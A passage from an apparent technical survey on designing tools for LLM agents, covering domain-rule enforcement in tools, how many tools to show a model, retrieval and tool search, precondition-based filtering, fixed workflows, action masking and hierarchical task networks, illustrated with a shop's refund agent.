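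It should also repeat each test. When Huang evaluated identical text twice, the ratio between the two costs was between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons, and about one comparison in eight would have looked like an improvement. The defects in SPRING-5 are of a realistic kind. Huang cites a study of 5,334 software parameters with rules attached, in which 86.2% of the rules appeared only in the code. But the defects in SPRING-5 are deliberate, so its figures do not measure how bad ordinary documentation is.

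### Building domain rules into the tools

A tool can enforce a rule as well as describe it if the rule is precise enough. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, automatically generated such tools from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and how they may relate to one another. Their agent read 30 chemistry papers about metal-organic polyhedra (cage-shaped molecules) and entered the procedures for making them into a database.

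A language model turned the ontologies into tools, which were the agent's only way to change the database. Formal rules, such as which units a temperature may have, became checks in the tools' code. Comments in the ontologies, such as advice on what counts as a separate step, became part of the instructions. In one case, the exchange went like this:

1. A paper stated that a mixture was "heated at 120 C for 12 h".
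2. The agent called the temperature tool with the value 120 and the unit "C".
3. The tool rejected the unit and listed the permitted ones, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin".
4. The agent repeated the call with "degree Celsius", and the tool stored the temperature.

Zhou and colleagues compared the database with 6,705 items that people had recorded from the same papers. The overall F1 score, which combines the share of the database's items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent found, was 0.826. Removing the checks and their feedback lowered the score for the steps of the procedures from 0.843 to 0.572, but lowered the score for chemicals only from 0.736 to 0.724. The scores for the other two categories hardly changed.

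The steps probably benefited most because they have to fit together. Without the checks, the agent numbered them inconsistently and split them unnecessarily. The experiment removed the checks and the messages together, so it does not show how much the messages contributed on their own.

Checks are also better at correcting what an agent records than at revealing what it has overlooked. Every chemical in the database was correct, but the agent had missed 42% of the chemicals in the papers. Zhou and colleagues tested one set of ontologies on one kind of paper and did not compare their tools with hand-written ones. Generating the tools and instructions cost only $5.70, and processing each paper cost $3.35.

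A shop with one refund policy hardly needs an ontology, but it can divide its rules in the same way:

| Rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The reason is one of the listed ones | Schema |
| No refund exceeds €200 | Schema and the tool's code |
| A refund is no more than the customer paid, minus earlier refunds | The tool's code, which reads the order |
| `not_delivered` applies only if the courier has not recorded a delivery | The tool's code, which reads the courier's record |
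| `wrong_item` takes priority over `returned` if the customer still has the item | Description |

For the kettle, the third rule stops the €150 refund that the schema allowed, and the tool can return the highest permitted amount so that the model can correct the call. The rule does not stop the refund of 35 cents, because a partial refund may be legitimate. The shop could add a `refund_type` argument with the values `full` and `partial`, and have the code reject a full refund that differs from the price. If a customer falsely reported a broken kettle, the refund call would still pass every check, because it would have the right form and agree with the shop's records.

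## Limiting how many actions the model sees

Even a well-defined tool has drawbacks when the agent doesn't use it. Its definition takes up room in the model's context, its name may resemble another tool's, and it may offer a plausible but worse way to do the task. A designer can reduce these drawbacks by showing the model only some of the available tools, but a tool that the task requires may then be hidden.

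### What an unused tool costs

Anthropic gives the example of an agent with five MCP servers, whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins. The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they use. GitHub's 35 tools use about 26,000 tokens, or 740 each, while Slack's 11 use about 21,000, or 1,900 each. As in Minton's utility problem, a definition is worth including only if its benefit outweighs the tokens it takes up.

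According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and supplying the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

*Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a Microsoft Research survey published in September 2025, describes a wider problem in which tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together. Its example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system whose agents can browse the web, write code and use a terminal. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the system can work on a code repository through the website, the terminal or the new tools, but mixing them can cause problems. Switching to another branch (a parallel version of the code) on the website leaves the terminal on the old one, and permission to use the MCP tools does not log the browser in.

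A team that builds a whole agent can test its tools together and change the ones that cause confusion. Easterbrook and Payne point out in *Tool-space Interference* that MCP removes this safeguard, because any user can add tools that nobody has tested together.

Microsoft Research examined 1,470 servers. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. Name collisions affected 775 tools, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. Some harnesses reject duplicate names. Others add a prefix to tell them apart, but a prefix does not help the model choose between `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search`. The survey counted features that can cause interference and did not measure how often they made an agent fail.

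### Experiments with catalogue size

Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EarthVerse*, varied the catalogue of an agent that investigates natural disasters. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and had to establish what happened from a folder of reports, weather records and satellite data. Six general tools, including one that runs Python, were sufficient for every task. Each larger catalogue added specialised tools:

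| Tools | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 64.98 | 58.66 | 59.98 | 59.77 | 60.01 | 63.54 | 55.18 |

The score is the average of two marks out of 100, one for the answer and one for the work behind it. With all 170 tools, the agent scored 9.80 points lower than with six and used 19% more tokens. Cui and colleagues suggest that similar tools are built on different assumptions about units or time periods, and that the agent then combines their results as if they were comparable.

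The agent scored almost five points higher with 100 tools than with ten, so the decline was not steady. The sample was also small. It apparently had 20 tasks, since the average numbers of tool calls are all multiples of 1/20. On the same tasks, replacing the tools' names with meaningless ones lowered the score by 8.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 23.57 to a gain of 6.33. That interval includes zero, so the similar drop of 9.80 points could also be due to chance.

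Choosing tools was also not the agent's main difficulty. When it started from a menu of 20 tools, a hint about which kinds of tool were useful raised its score by 2.19 points, while a list of the relevant files raised it by 14.72 points.

*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on synthetic questions, most of which require a chain of tools, such as a price lookup followed by a calculation. As the researchers added irrelevant tools, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 44.6% with 30 tools to 34.5% with 240, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. The software runs every available tool, though, and gives the model all the results. The decline is therefore evidence that irrelevant results distract these models, but the test doesn't measure how well they choose between tools.

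These experiments do not establish a universal limit. OpenAI's developer guide recommends fewer than 20 tools at a time, but calls this "just a soft suggestion". Zhang and colleagues found that the best number of tools to show Qwen2.5-7B, from the same set of 15, ranged from one to 14 depending on the type of question. Similarity between tools also matters. Huang found in SPRING-5 that adding unrelated tools did not raise an agent's cost.

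### Retrieval by description

The simplest way to shorten the menu is to pick the tools before the model starts work:

1. Software compares the customer's request with the name and description of every tool in the catalogue.
2. It ranks the tools by similarity. BM25, a standard search formula, scores the words that the two texts share and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the embeddings.
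3. The harness shows the model the K highest-ranked tools.

This method works less well when a request describes a problem, because tool descriptions describe operations. "My kettle arrived broken" shares no words with "Pays money back for one order", so BM25 would not match the request to `issue_refund`. Embedding search may find `issue_refund` but still miss `read_policy`, because a customer has no reason to mention the policy.

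### A search tool that the model calls itself

Anthropic's tool search leaves the timing and the wording of the search to the model:

1. The designer marks the less common tools with `defer_loading: true`. The model's context then contains only the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and the few tools that the agent uses most.
2. When the model needs something else, it calls the search tool with a query such as "github".
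3. The search tool compares the query with the tools' names and descriptions, using a text pattern or BM25.
4. Anthropic's software adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context. Typically there are three to five, with about 3,000 tokens in all.
5. The model calls one of them, or searches again in different words.

In Anthropic's example of a catalogue with more than 50 tools, tool search reduces the context used from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On internal tests with large catalogues, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained fewer points, but its errors fell by a similar share (42%, compared with 49% for Opus 4). Anthropic's announcement does not state how many tools or tasks the tests had, so we can't tell from these results how large a catalogue must be before it needs search. Both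 models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, which may gain less.

Each search adds a step, and the model won't search for a tool without some indication that a suitable one exists. Anthropic therefore advises designers to list the available kinds of tool in the system prompt and to keep the three to five most-used tools visible to the model at all times. It expects tool search to help less when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses all of them.

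### A stored menu for each recurring task

Zhang and colleagues ignore the descriptions and look at which tools' results the model relied on in earlier requests. Their method is called Likelihood-Only Tool Scoring, or LOTS. In one of their examples, an agent with 120 tools had to price 12 items, convert the total into another currency and subtract a prepayment of 960. Its answer was 11.86, which was correct. LOTS then did the following:

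1. It calculated how probable the model found this answer, given the results of all the tools. The average log-probability per token was −0.13.
2. It removed the result of one tool, reran any tool that depended on it, and repeated the calculation for the same answer. Without the price lookup, the average was −2.69.
3. It took the difference as the tool's leave-one-out score.
4. It averaged each tool's scores over four requests of the same type and saved the three highest-scoring tools as the menu for later ones.

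If y is the answer, h is the context with all the results, and L is the average log-probability per token, the score of tool s is

I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h without s).

For the price lookup this is 2.56, so each token of the answer became about 13 times less probable on average. A web search that found nothing scored 0.20. The price lookup, the exchange rate and the calculator each averaged between 2.21 and 2.34 over the four requests, while the next-highest tool averaged 0.27. On 40 other requests of this type, the menu of three tools raised the success rate from 22.5% to 67.5%.

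Two of the four answers were wrong, but the right tools still scored well because the score measures which tools the model relied on, regardless of whether its answer was correct. LOTS can therefore rank tools without anyone marking the answers, but it could keep a tool that regularly misleads the model. The researchers did, however, use correct answers to decide how many tools to keep.

On the synthetic questions, LOTS beat the full menu of 15 tools with all eight models, by 3.8 to 25.0 points. It also helped six of seven models on GTA-Atomic, where the agent makes its own tool calls to answer questions about images. Qwen3.5-9B improved there from 40.2% to 45.5%, or six more correct answers out of 112.

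It is important to give each task its own menu of actions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% when all ten types of question shared one menu and 82.8% when each type had its own. Dividing the questions into 20 groups instead of ten made almost no difference, so a shop that is unsure whether late parcels and lost parcels are one task or two can safely give them separate menus.

LOTS needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not supply, but a menu from one model often works for another. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), rankings from a different model beat full documentation in 18 of 20 pairings. A harder problem is that LOTS can score only tools the agent has had on its menu. When the researchers allowed at most 16 of 120 tools per request and added random ones to find what was missing, the final menus contained only 41% of the necessary tools after 30 batches of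 four requests.

### Why retrieval helps in some tests and fails in others

The results for retrieval and search look contradictory:

| Test and model | Tools outside the menu | All tools | Shortened menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-7B | Unavailable | 69.6% | 19.3% (BM25) |
| GTA-Atomic, Qwen3.5-9B | Unavailable | 40.2% | 14.3% (BM25) |
| EarthVerse, GPT-5.5 | Unavailable | 55.2 | 66.4 (top 20 by description) |
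| BFCL, Qwen3.5-9B | Callable, with less documentation | 23.1% | 27.1% (BM25) |
| Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 | Available through search | 79.5% | 88.1% (tool search) |

This is probably because a chain fails if any one of its tools is missing. In the currency task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 1% of requests when shown only the best-ranked tool, none with the best two, 72% with all three and 16% with all 15. If retrieval finds each necessary tool 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 51% of the time (0.8^3), so a task that requires all three can succeed at most 51% of the time.

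The scores fit this explanation. Of the ten types of synthetic question, one requires no tools and another at most a calculator. With a suitable menu, Qwen2.5-7B solved 99% and 94% of these. If it failed every question of the other eight types, its average would be 19.3%, which is exactly its score with BM25. Zhang and colleagues also let BM25 select only as many tools as LOTS had chosen, often two or three, so a single irrelevant tool could displace a necessary one. But allowing more tools did not always help. With four tools for every type of question, dense retrieval still scored 61 points below LOTS.

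The agents in the lower rows of the table had ways to recover. On BFCL, the model could still call a tool that BM25 had ranked low. Claude could search again. The EarthVerse agent had room for 20 tools on its menu and ran Python about four times per task, so it could often write a substitute for a missing specialist tool. When Cui and colleagues allowed only specialist tools, the score was 60.1.

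These tests also used different models and tasks, so the comparison does not prove that recovery caused the difference in results. But it suggests that designers should be more cautious about removing tools than about hiding them where the model can still find them.

### Bits-over-Random

A longer menu is more likely to include the right tool, even if software fills it at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, introduced a measure called Bits-over-Random (BoR) that corrects for this:

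BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand).

P_obs is the share of requests for which the menu includes the right tool, and P_rand is the share for which a random menu of the same length would include it. If one of N tools is right and the menu lists K of them, P_rand is K/N. A random menu of six tools out of 60 includes the right one 10% of the time. A search that includes it 80% of the time does so eight times as often, which is 3 bits (log₂ 8).

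The highest possible value is log₂(N/K), because P_obs cannot exceed 1. Once a longer menu no longer includes more of the right tools, doubling its length lowers the value by one bit.

If any of R tools would count as a success, the chance level is higher:

P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When K × R/N reaches about 3, a random menu succeeds at least 95% of the time. For a refund that takes five of the 60 operations, this happens at 36 tools. A search that puts "at least one relevant tool" on a menu that long has achieved almost nothing, and the refund still requires the other four.

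Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, used BoR to train a small program that reads a ranked list of tools and sets a cutoff. On 370 functions from BFCL, ranked by BM25, the shortened lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, compared with 90.8% for fixed-length lists of 50. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the variable-length lists and 87.1% of the time from fixed-length lists of five.

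When the tools were ranked better, with embeddings instead of BM25, the fixed menu of five overtook the program in coverage. It included the right function 97.5% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the program, which stopped after 1.4 tools on average. The program's menus still had the higher BoR, at roughly 7.8 bits compared with 6.2. Short menus raise BoR so much that a designer who maximised it alone would hide too many necessary tools.

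### A menu length for the refund agent

The refund agent has only a few tools and uses several of them in almost every conversation, so the shop shows the model all of them. A search that found each tool 93% of the time would find all five tools for a refund only 70% of the time (0.93^5).

The shop might still want the agent to handle rarer requests, such as changing the name on an invoice. In its test copy, it turns each of the interface's 60 operations into a searchable tool and collects 200 requests that each require one unusual operation. It then varies the number of tools that a search returns:

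| Tools returned | Right tool included | By chance | BoR | Right choice if included | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.7% | 5.2 | 99% | 59% |
| 3 | 85% | 5% | 4.1 | 97% | 82% |
| 5 | 93% | 8.3% | 3.5 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 16.7% | 2.5 | 92% | 87% |
| 20 | 96% | 33.3% | 1.5 | 88% | 84% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% | 80% |

BoR is highest for a single tool, but showing only one would leave 40% of these requests without the operation they need. BoR is more useful for comparing neighbouring rows than for choosing the row with the highest score. It falls by one bit between five and ten tools, because the search finds hardly any more of the right tools and the extra five are little better than random picks. The last column, which multiplies coverage by the accuracy of the model's choice, is nearly the same for five and ten. The shop chooses five because that adds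 half as many tokens as ten, and it lets the model search again if none of the five fits.

Before the agent goes live, the shop removes operations such as the customer-list export from the searchable catalogue, because the agent can call any tool its search can find. Some of the remaining tools are suitable only at certain moments, so the shop can also hide them when their preconditions aren't met.

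## Offering an action only when its conditions hold

Calling `issue_refund` before a positive eligibility check is an expensive mistake. To offer the tool only after that check, the shop has to write down what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Planning researchers have had a notation for this since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS.

### The refund in STRIPS

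STRIPS describes a situation as a set of facts. It describes an action by its preconditions and by the facts that the action adds and deletes. The five refund actions could look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | none | `order_found` | none |
| `read_policy` | none | `policy_read` | none |
| `check_eligibility` | `order_found`, `policy_read` | `eligible` | none |
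| `issue_refund` | `eligible`, `refund_open` | `refund_paid` | `refund_open` |
| `notify_customer` | `refund_paid` | `customer_told` | none |

At the start only `refund_open` holds, and the goal is to have both `refund_paid` and `customer_told`. Let R be an action's preconditions, E the facts it adds and D the facts it deletes. The agent may take the action in state s if R ⊆ s, and the next state is

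s′ = (s − D) ∪ E.

`issue_refund` requires `refund_open` and deletes it, so the agent can't pay the same refund twice. Only two of the 7,776 possible sequences of five calls reach the goal, because the two lookups can come in either order but the other steps must come in a fixed order.

STRIPS assumes that an action always has its listed effects, but a real eligibility check can find an order ineligible. The shop's software should therefore add `eligible` only if the check finds the order eligible. It also needs to store separate facts for each order, or a successful check on a kettle would permit a refund on a toaster.

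### Showing only the next tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses tools' preconditions and effects to decide which tools to offer a language model. Tools chosen for their relevance to the request can be useless at the current step. The paper's method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), offers only the next tool on a shortest path to the goal.

Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires and the facts it produces, with an optional cost and risk level. Before each step, the software runs a breadth-first search, which tries all paths of one tool before any path of two:

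1. It starts with the facts that hold now and an empty path.
2. For every tool whose requirements are among these facts, it adds the facts the tool produces. It saves the resulting set with the path that led there, unless the same set has come up before.
3. It repeats this from each saved set, in the order it found them, until it reaches a set that contains the whole goal.
4. It shows the model the first tool on that path. If there is no path, it shows nothing.

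The model fills in the arguments, the harness runs the tool and adds the facts it produces, and the search starts again.

For a refund, the model would be offered `find_order`, `read_policy`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund` and `notify_customer`, one at a time. A fixed rule sets which of the two lookups comes first. Even with `hand_to_employee` included, the search reaches at most 14 different sets of facts, because taking the same actions in a different order leads to the same set.

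### Results with 100 tools

Babu and Iyer tested six ways of choosing the menu on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, such as moving a dentist's appointment. Their catalogue had 100 synthetic tools, many of them deliberate distractors. With four models, this made 2,448 runs. A premature action is one that sends, updates, shares or deletes something too early:

| Tools shown | Success | Wrong tools per task | Premature actions per task | Tools per step | Tokens per task |
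|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 | 100 | 24,569 |
| Best 5 by keyword | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 | 5 | 4,407 |
| Best 10 by keyword | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 | 10 | 5,039 |
| All with preconditions met | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| Whole path to the goal | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
| Next tool only (CMTF) | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1 | 2,405 |

CMTF used about 90% fewer tokens than the full menu. Hiding the later steps contributed little, since showing the whole path gave the same success rate and used only 6% more tokens than CMTF.

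The gain in success came from two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose from 48% to 94% and Nova 2 Pro Preview's from 83% to 100%. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, so CMTF only reduced their wrong calls and token use.

Filtering actions by their preconditions without considering the goal did worse than showing the model every action. This may be because the model can't see actions it will need later. For example, if the task is to move an appointment, `update_event` is hidden until the agent finds the appointment, and until then `create_event` may look like the best way to move it.

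The 99% mainly reflects the planner's performance. When only one tool is visible, the search has already selected it, and the model just has to write a valid call. Babu and Iyer supplied the contracts, the starting facts and the goals, and each task had one intended chain of tools. The tools returned replies prepared in advance, so no real service failed or returned something unexpected. A task failed if the model chose a tool with no prepared reply, which could penalise a workable alternative. If a task is this predictable, an ordinary program could run the steps in order and use the model only to read the customer's message.

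### Wrong facts, contracts and goals

CMTF leaves out the deletions in STRIPS. Its update is s′ = s ∪ E, so once a fact is true it never becomes false. CMTF won't pay the kettle refund twice, but only because a shortest path never includes a second payment. It can't express a rule that forbids one. If the customer then reports a broken toaster from another order, `refund_paid` and `customer_told` still hold, so the goal counts as met and the filter shows no tool.

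A negative eligibility check would be worse, because the update adds every fact in the contract regardless of what the tool returned. `eligible` is therefore added to the state even when the answer is no, and `issue_refund` is then the only action offered to the model. The model can't pass the case to an employee, because `hand_to_employee` is not on a shortest path to a refund. *ToolGate* (2026) is safer in this case because it stores each fact with its value and type, so a precondition can require the value to be yes.

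A wrong contract can also hide a tool that the agent needs. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models write the contracts and tested them on 283 steps where the right tool was known. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the tools' documentation, the filter showed the right tool 84.1% of the time, a wrong one 8.1% and none 7.8%. In one typical error, the documentation said that a calendar search returned a list of events, but the next tool required the identifier of a single event. The two contracts didn't connect, so the filter found no path.

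Adding records of the facts before and after each call raised the share of right tools to 100%. In full runs with four models, the resulting contracts had a 98% success rate, compared with 99% for hand-written ones. But the records came mostly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, and a shop's records may contain few examples of its rarer requests.

The filter also needs the correct goal. A customer who writes "my kettle arrived broken" may want a replacement, but a filter aiming for `refund_paid` would lead the agent to a refund instead. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) measured this problem on 120 tasks with 32 tools and seven models. When the software always accepted the most likely goal, the agent completed a wrong one in 19.4% of runs, and in 46.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. The paper's solution is to treat asking the user a question as another action, which produces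 the missing fact `goal_specified`. This reduced wrong goals to 2.5% of runs overall and raised success from 80.1% to 97.0%, but the agent asked an unnecessary question in 16.8% of runs where the request was already clear.

For a strong model, filtering tools by a guessed goal can be worse than not filtering them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of these tasks with all the tools visible and 88.3% when the filter used the most likely goal. With clarifying questions, it completed all of them, three more than with all the tools visible. Filtering can therefore improve such a model's accuracy only slightly, although the average token saving across the seven models was 71%.

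### Workflows with fixed stages

Instead of searching for a path at every step, a designer can draw the permitted paths in advance as a finite-state workflow. Each state is a stage of the task with its own tools or instructions, and transitions lead from one stage to another. In *SHERPA* (2025), a framework for building such agents, a transition names the event that triggers it and may have a guard, an extra condition that must hold. The refund could have four stages:

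| Stage | Tools | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | `find_order` | Decide, once the order is found |
| Decide | `read_policy`, `check_eligibility` | Pay after a yes, Close after a no |
| Pay | `issue_refund` | Close, once the payment is on record |
| Close | `notify_customer` | End |

`hand_to_employee` is available in every stage. Unlike the CMTF path, this workflow has a route for an ineligible order.

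A rule that specifies only which tool may follow another would be too weak. *Turnslide* (2026) gives the example of a car whose engine may start only when the doors are locked and the brake is pressed. A rule based only on the previous action might allow the engine to start after the brake is pressed, even with the doors open. A state records whether both conditions hold.

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this idea to language models. Its agent for database questions first lists the tables, then inspects them, writes a query and verifies the result. If a command fails, the agent moves to an error stage with instructions for repair. On 1,034 questions, GPT-3.5 answered 63.7% correctly with StateFlow and 50.7% with ReAct, a standard prompt that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. StateFlow cost $3.82 and ReAct $17.70, mainly because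 StateFlow used a short instruction at each stage instead of one long prompt with examples.

Part of the gain came from giving the model a better order of work. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow a similar order, GPT-3.5 reached 57.7%, which accounts for about half of StateFlow's improvement. The same rewrite did not help GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 60.2% with the original prompt, 57.9% with the new one and 69.3% with StateFlow. GPT-3.5's score fell by 5.9 points without the inspection stage, 4.9 without the error stage and only 1.5 without the verification stage. StateFlow mostly changes the instructions at each stage, and the model could still inspect a table while writing its query, so these results are weak evidence for blocking actions.

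### A workflow tested on customer service

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested a workflow on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model first turns each company's policy into a graph of steps and branches. During the conversation, a second model, the verifier, works as follows:

1. Each time the customer writes, the verifier goes through the graph from the last recorded position.
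2. It checks each step against the conversation and the tool results. A customer's claim to be eligible does not count until a tool confirms it.
3. It stops at the first step that the agent has not completed and sends the agent an instruction to do it.
4. Ordinary code saves the position. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the code blocks the call and the verifier sends a correction.

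The table gives pass^4 (success in all four attempts) for an agent running on GPT-5.4. The middle column is for PolicyGuard, which checks the conversation only when the agent tries to change something:

| Company | No guide | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% to 62%, and about 70% of that gain came from the telecoms company. Its agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check that it worked. The order of steps matters in 54% of the telecoms policy's requirements, compared with 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the shop. A check at the moment of a change comes too late if the agent has already given the customer the wrong instructions. Kang and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect verifier can guarantee a correct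 procedure only if it acts before every possible first mistake.

The refund agent is most like the shop, where the 1.8-point gain was not statistically significant, so the verifier would be hard to justify at about $0.40 per conversation.

Writing the workflow into the prompt did not work as well as tracking it. When Kang and colleagues gave the agent the graph but removed the verifier, pass^4 on tasks that required a permitted change did not improve for any company. For the shop, it fell from 55.6% to 30.6% in a smaller test with 36 such tasks. A verifier that read the original policy instead of the graph also scored 10 to 32.5 points lower overall than PolicyGuide.

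The block on early changes switches off after one rejected call and stays off until the customer's next message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. The verifier can also misjudge a step. PolicyGuide therefore makes errors less common but does not rule them out.

A fixed workflow has trouble with cases its designer did not foresee. *MetaAgent* (2025) lets an agent retry a stage or return to an earlier one when a mistake is found. The refund agent could go back from Pay to Identify if the customer had given the wrong order number. But as *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out, existing systems fix the set of stages before the task begins. The case of a customer who received someone else's parcel as well as a broken kettle may not fit any of those stages.

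### Action masking in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train game-playing programs face the same problem on a larger scale. In the strategy game Dota 2, a program can have more than 1.8 million possible actions, most of which are invalid at any moment. The usual solution is action masking, which works like the token masking used for typed tool calls.

The program's neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If l(a) is the score of action a, then

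π(a | s) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Masking sets the score of every invalid action to minus infinity, or in practice to a number such as −100,000,000, before this calculation.

Masking also affects what the program learns. After a rewarded action, training normally raises that action's score and lowers all the others, but with a mask, the scores of invalid actions don't change. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this is still a correct training step for the masked policy. In each state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and the mathematics of training allows both.

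They then compared masking with penalties for invalid actions in a small strategy game where the task was to harvest resources. A random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and only 0.35% on the largest. With masking, the program learned the task on all four maps and scored 40 points. With the best penalty, it also scored 40 on the smallest map, but no penalty produced an average score above 1 on the larger ones. There, the program trained with penalties rarely found a reward by chance, so it had almost nothing else to learn from.

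A program trained this way comes to depend on its mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the score fell to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. On those two maps, the program selected an invalid unit at least 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. A developer who trains an agent with restricted tools should test it again before lifting the restriction.

### Learning which actions to remove

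A mask needs rules that state which actions are invalid. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, had a program learn them from rejections in Zork, a text adventure that answers impossible commands with messages such as "you cannot take that". One network learned to play while another learned to predict rejections. The software removed an action only if

predicted rejection − uncertainty > threshold,

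so an action that the program had rarely tried stayed available. If the predictions fit a linear model, this rule keeps all valid actions with a chosen high probability.

In a quest with 215 actions, the program did about as well as one with a hand-picked list of 35. Learned elimination did not make up for a much longer list in the full game, where the program scored 39 points with 131 actions that a tutorial recommended but 16 with 1,227 actions. Earlier programs with similar numbers of actions had scored lower, at 13.5 and 8.8 respectively. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) instead used the rejections to change the program's estimates of how good each action is, without removing any actions.

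Learning from rejections suits a game, where a rejected command uses up one turn. A refund agent could learn from rejected calls in a test copy of the shop, but if the live shop accepts a wrong payment, the agent gets no rejection to learn from. The shop already knows its refund rules, so it should write the conditions itself.

### Conditions for the refund agent

The STRIPS table at the start of this section would cause a problem in the shop. It allows `notify_customer` only after a payment, but the agent also has to email customers who must send a photo of the damage before any refund. The shop therefore adds an argument for the type of message and attaches the condition to one of its values:

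| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| `find_order`, `read_policy`, `hand_to_employee` | None |
| `check_eligibility` | The order exists |
| `issue_refund` | The latest check for this order returned yes, and the shop has not yet paid this request |
| `notify_customer`, refund confirmation | The payment is on record |
| `notify_customer`, other messages | None |

Before running a call, the harness reads these facts from the shop's records, not from the conversation. It doesn't require the agent to read the policy first, because the code behind `check_eligibility` can apply it.

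The shop leaves all the tool definitions in the model's context and has the harness reject calls whose conditions don't hold. The model can plan better if it knows that `issue_refund` exists. The harness can also name the missing step when it rejects a call, for example "No refund was issued. Call check_eligibility for order R-048213 first."

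## Breaking tasks into a hierarchy

A condition on `issue_refund` determines when the agent may pay, but not how it should handle a complaint from start to finish. A hierarchy divides this work into smaller tasks, and divides those again until only single actions remain. The designer can then test each task separately and give it only the tools it needs, but the agent can solve a problem only in ways the division allows.

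### Hierarchical task networks

Planning researchers have used hierarchies since the 1970s, mostly as hierarchical task networks (HTNs). In an HTN, a primitive task is an action the agent can take directly, with preconditions and effects as in STRIPS. A compound task, such as resolving a complaint, has to be broken down first. A method is one way to break it down, with a condition and a list of subtasks.

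The shop could write these methods for a complaint about a broken item:

| Compound task | Condition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| `resolve_broken_item` | None | `assess_claim`, `settle_claim` |
| `assess_claim` | None | `find_order`, `read_policy`, `check_eligibility` |
| `settle_claim` | Eligible, and the customer wants a refund | `issue_refund`, `notify_customer` |
| `settle_claim` | Eligible, and the customer wants a replacement | `hand_to_employee` |
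| `settle_claim` | Not eligible | `notify_customer` |

The software keeps a list of tasks and always works on the first one. For the broken kettle, it proceeds as follows:

1. The list contains only `resolve_broken_item`. Its one method replaces it with `assess_claim` and `settle_claim`.
2. `assess_claim` is also compound, so the software replaces it with the three lookups.
3. The lookups are primitive. The agent carries them out, and the eligibility check returns yes.
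4. Only `settle_claim` remains. The customer wants a refund, so the first of its three methods applies, and the list becomes `issue_refund` and `notify_customer`.
5. The agent pays the refund and emails the customer. The list is empty, so the complaint is resolved.

These methods permit three sequences of actions, one for each way to settle the claim. A traditional HTN planner works out the whole sequence before acting, so it would need the result of the eligibility check in advance. An agent can wait for the result before it breaks down `settle_claim`.

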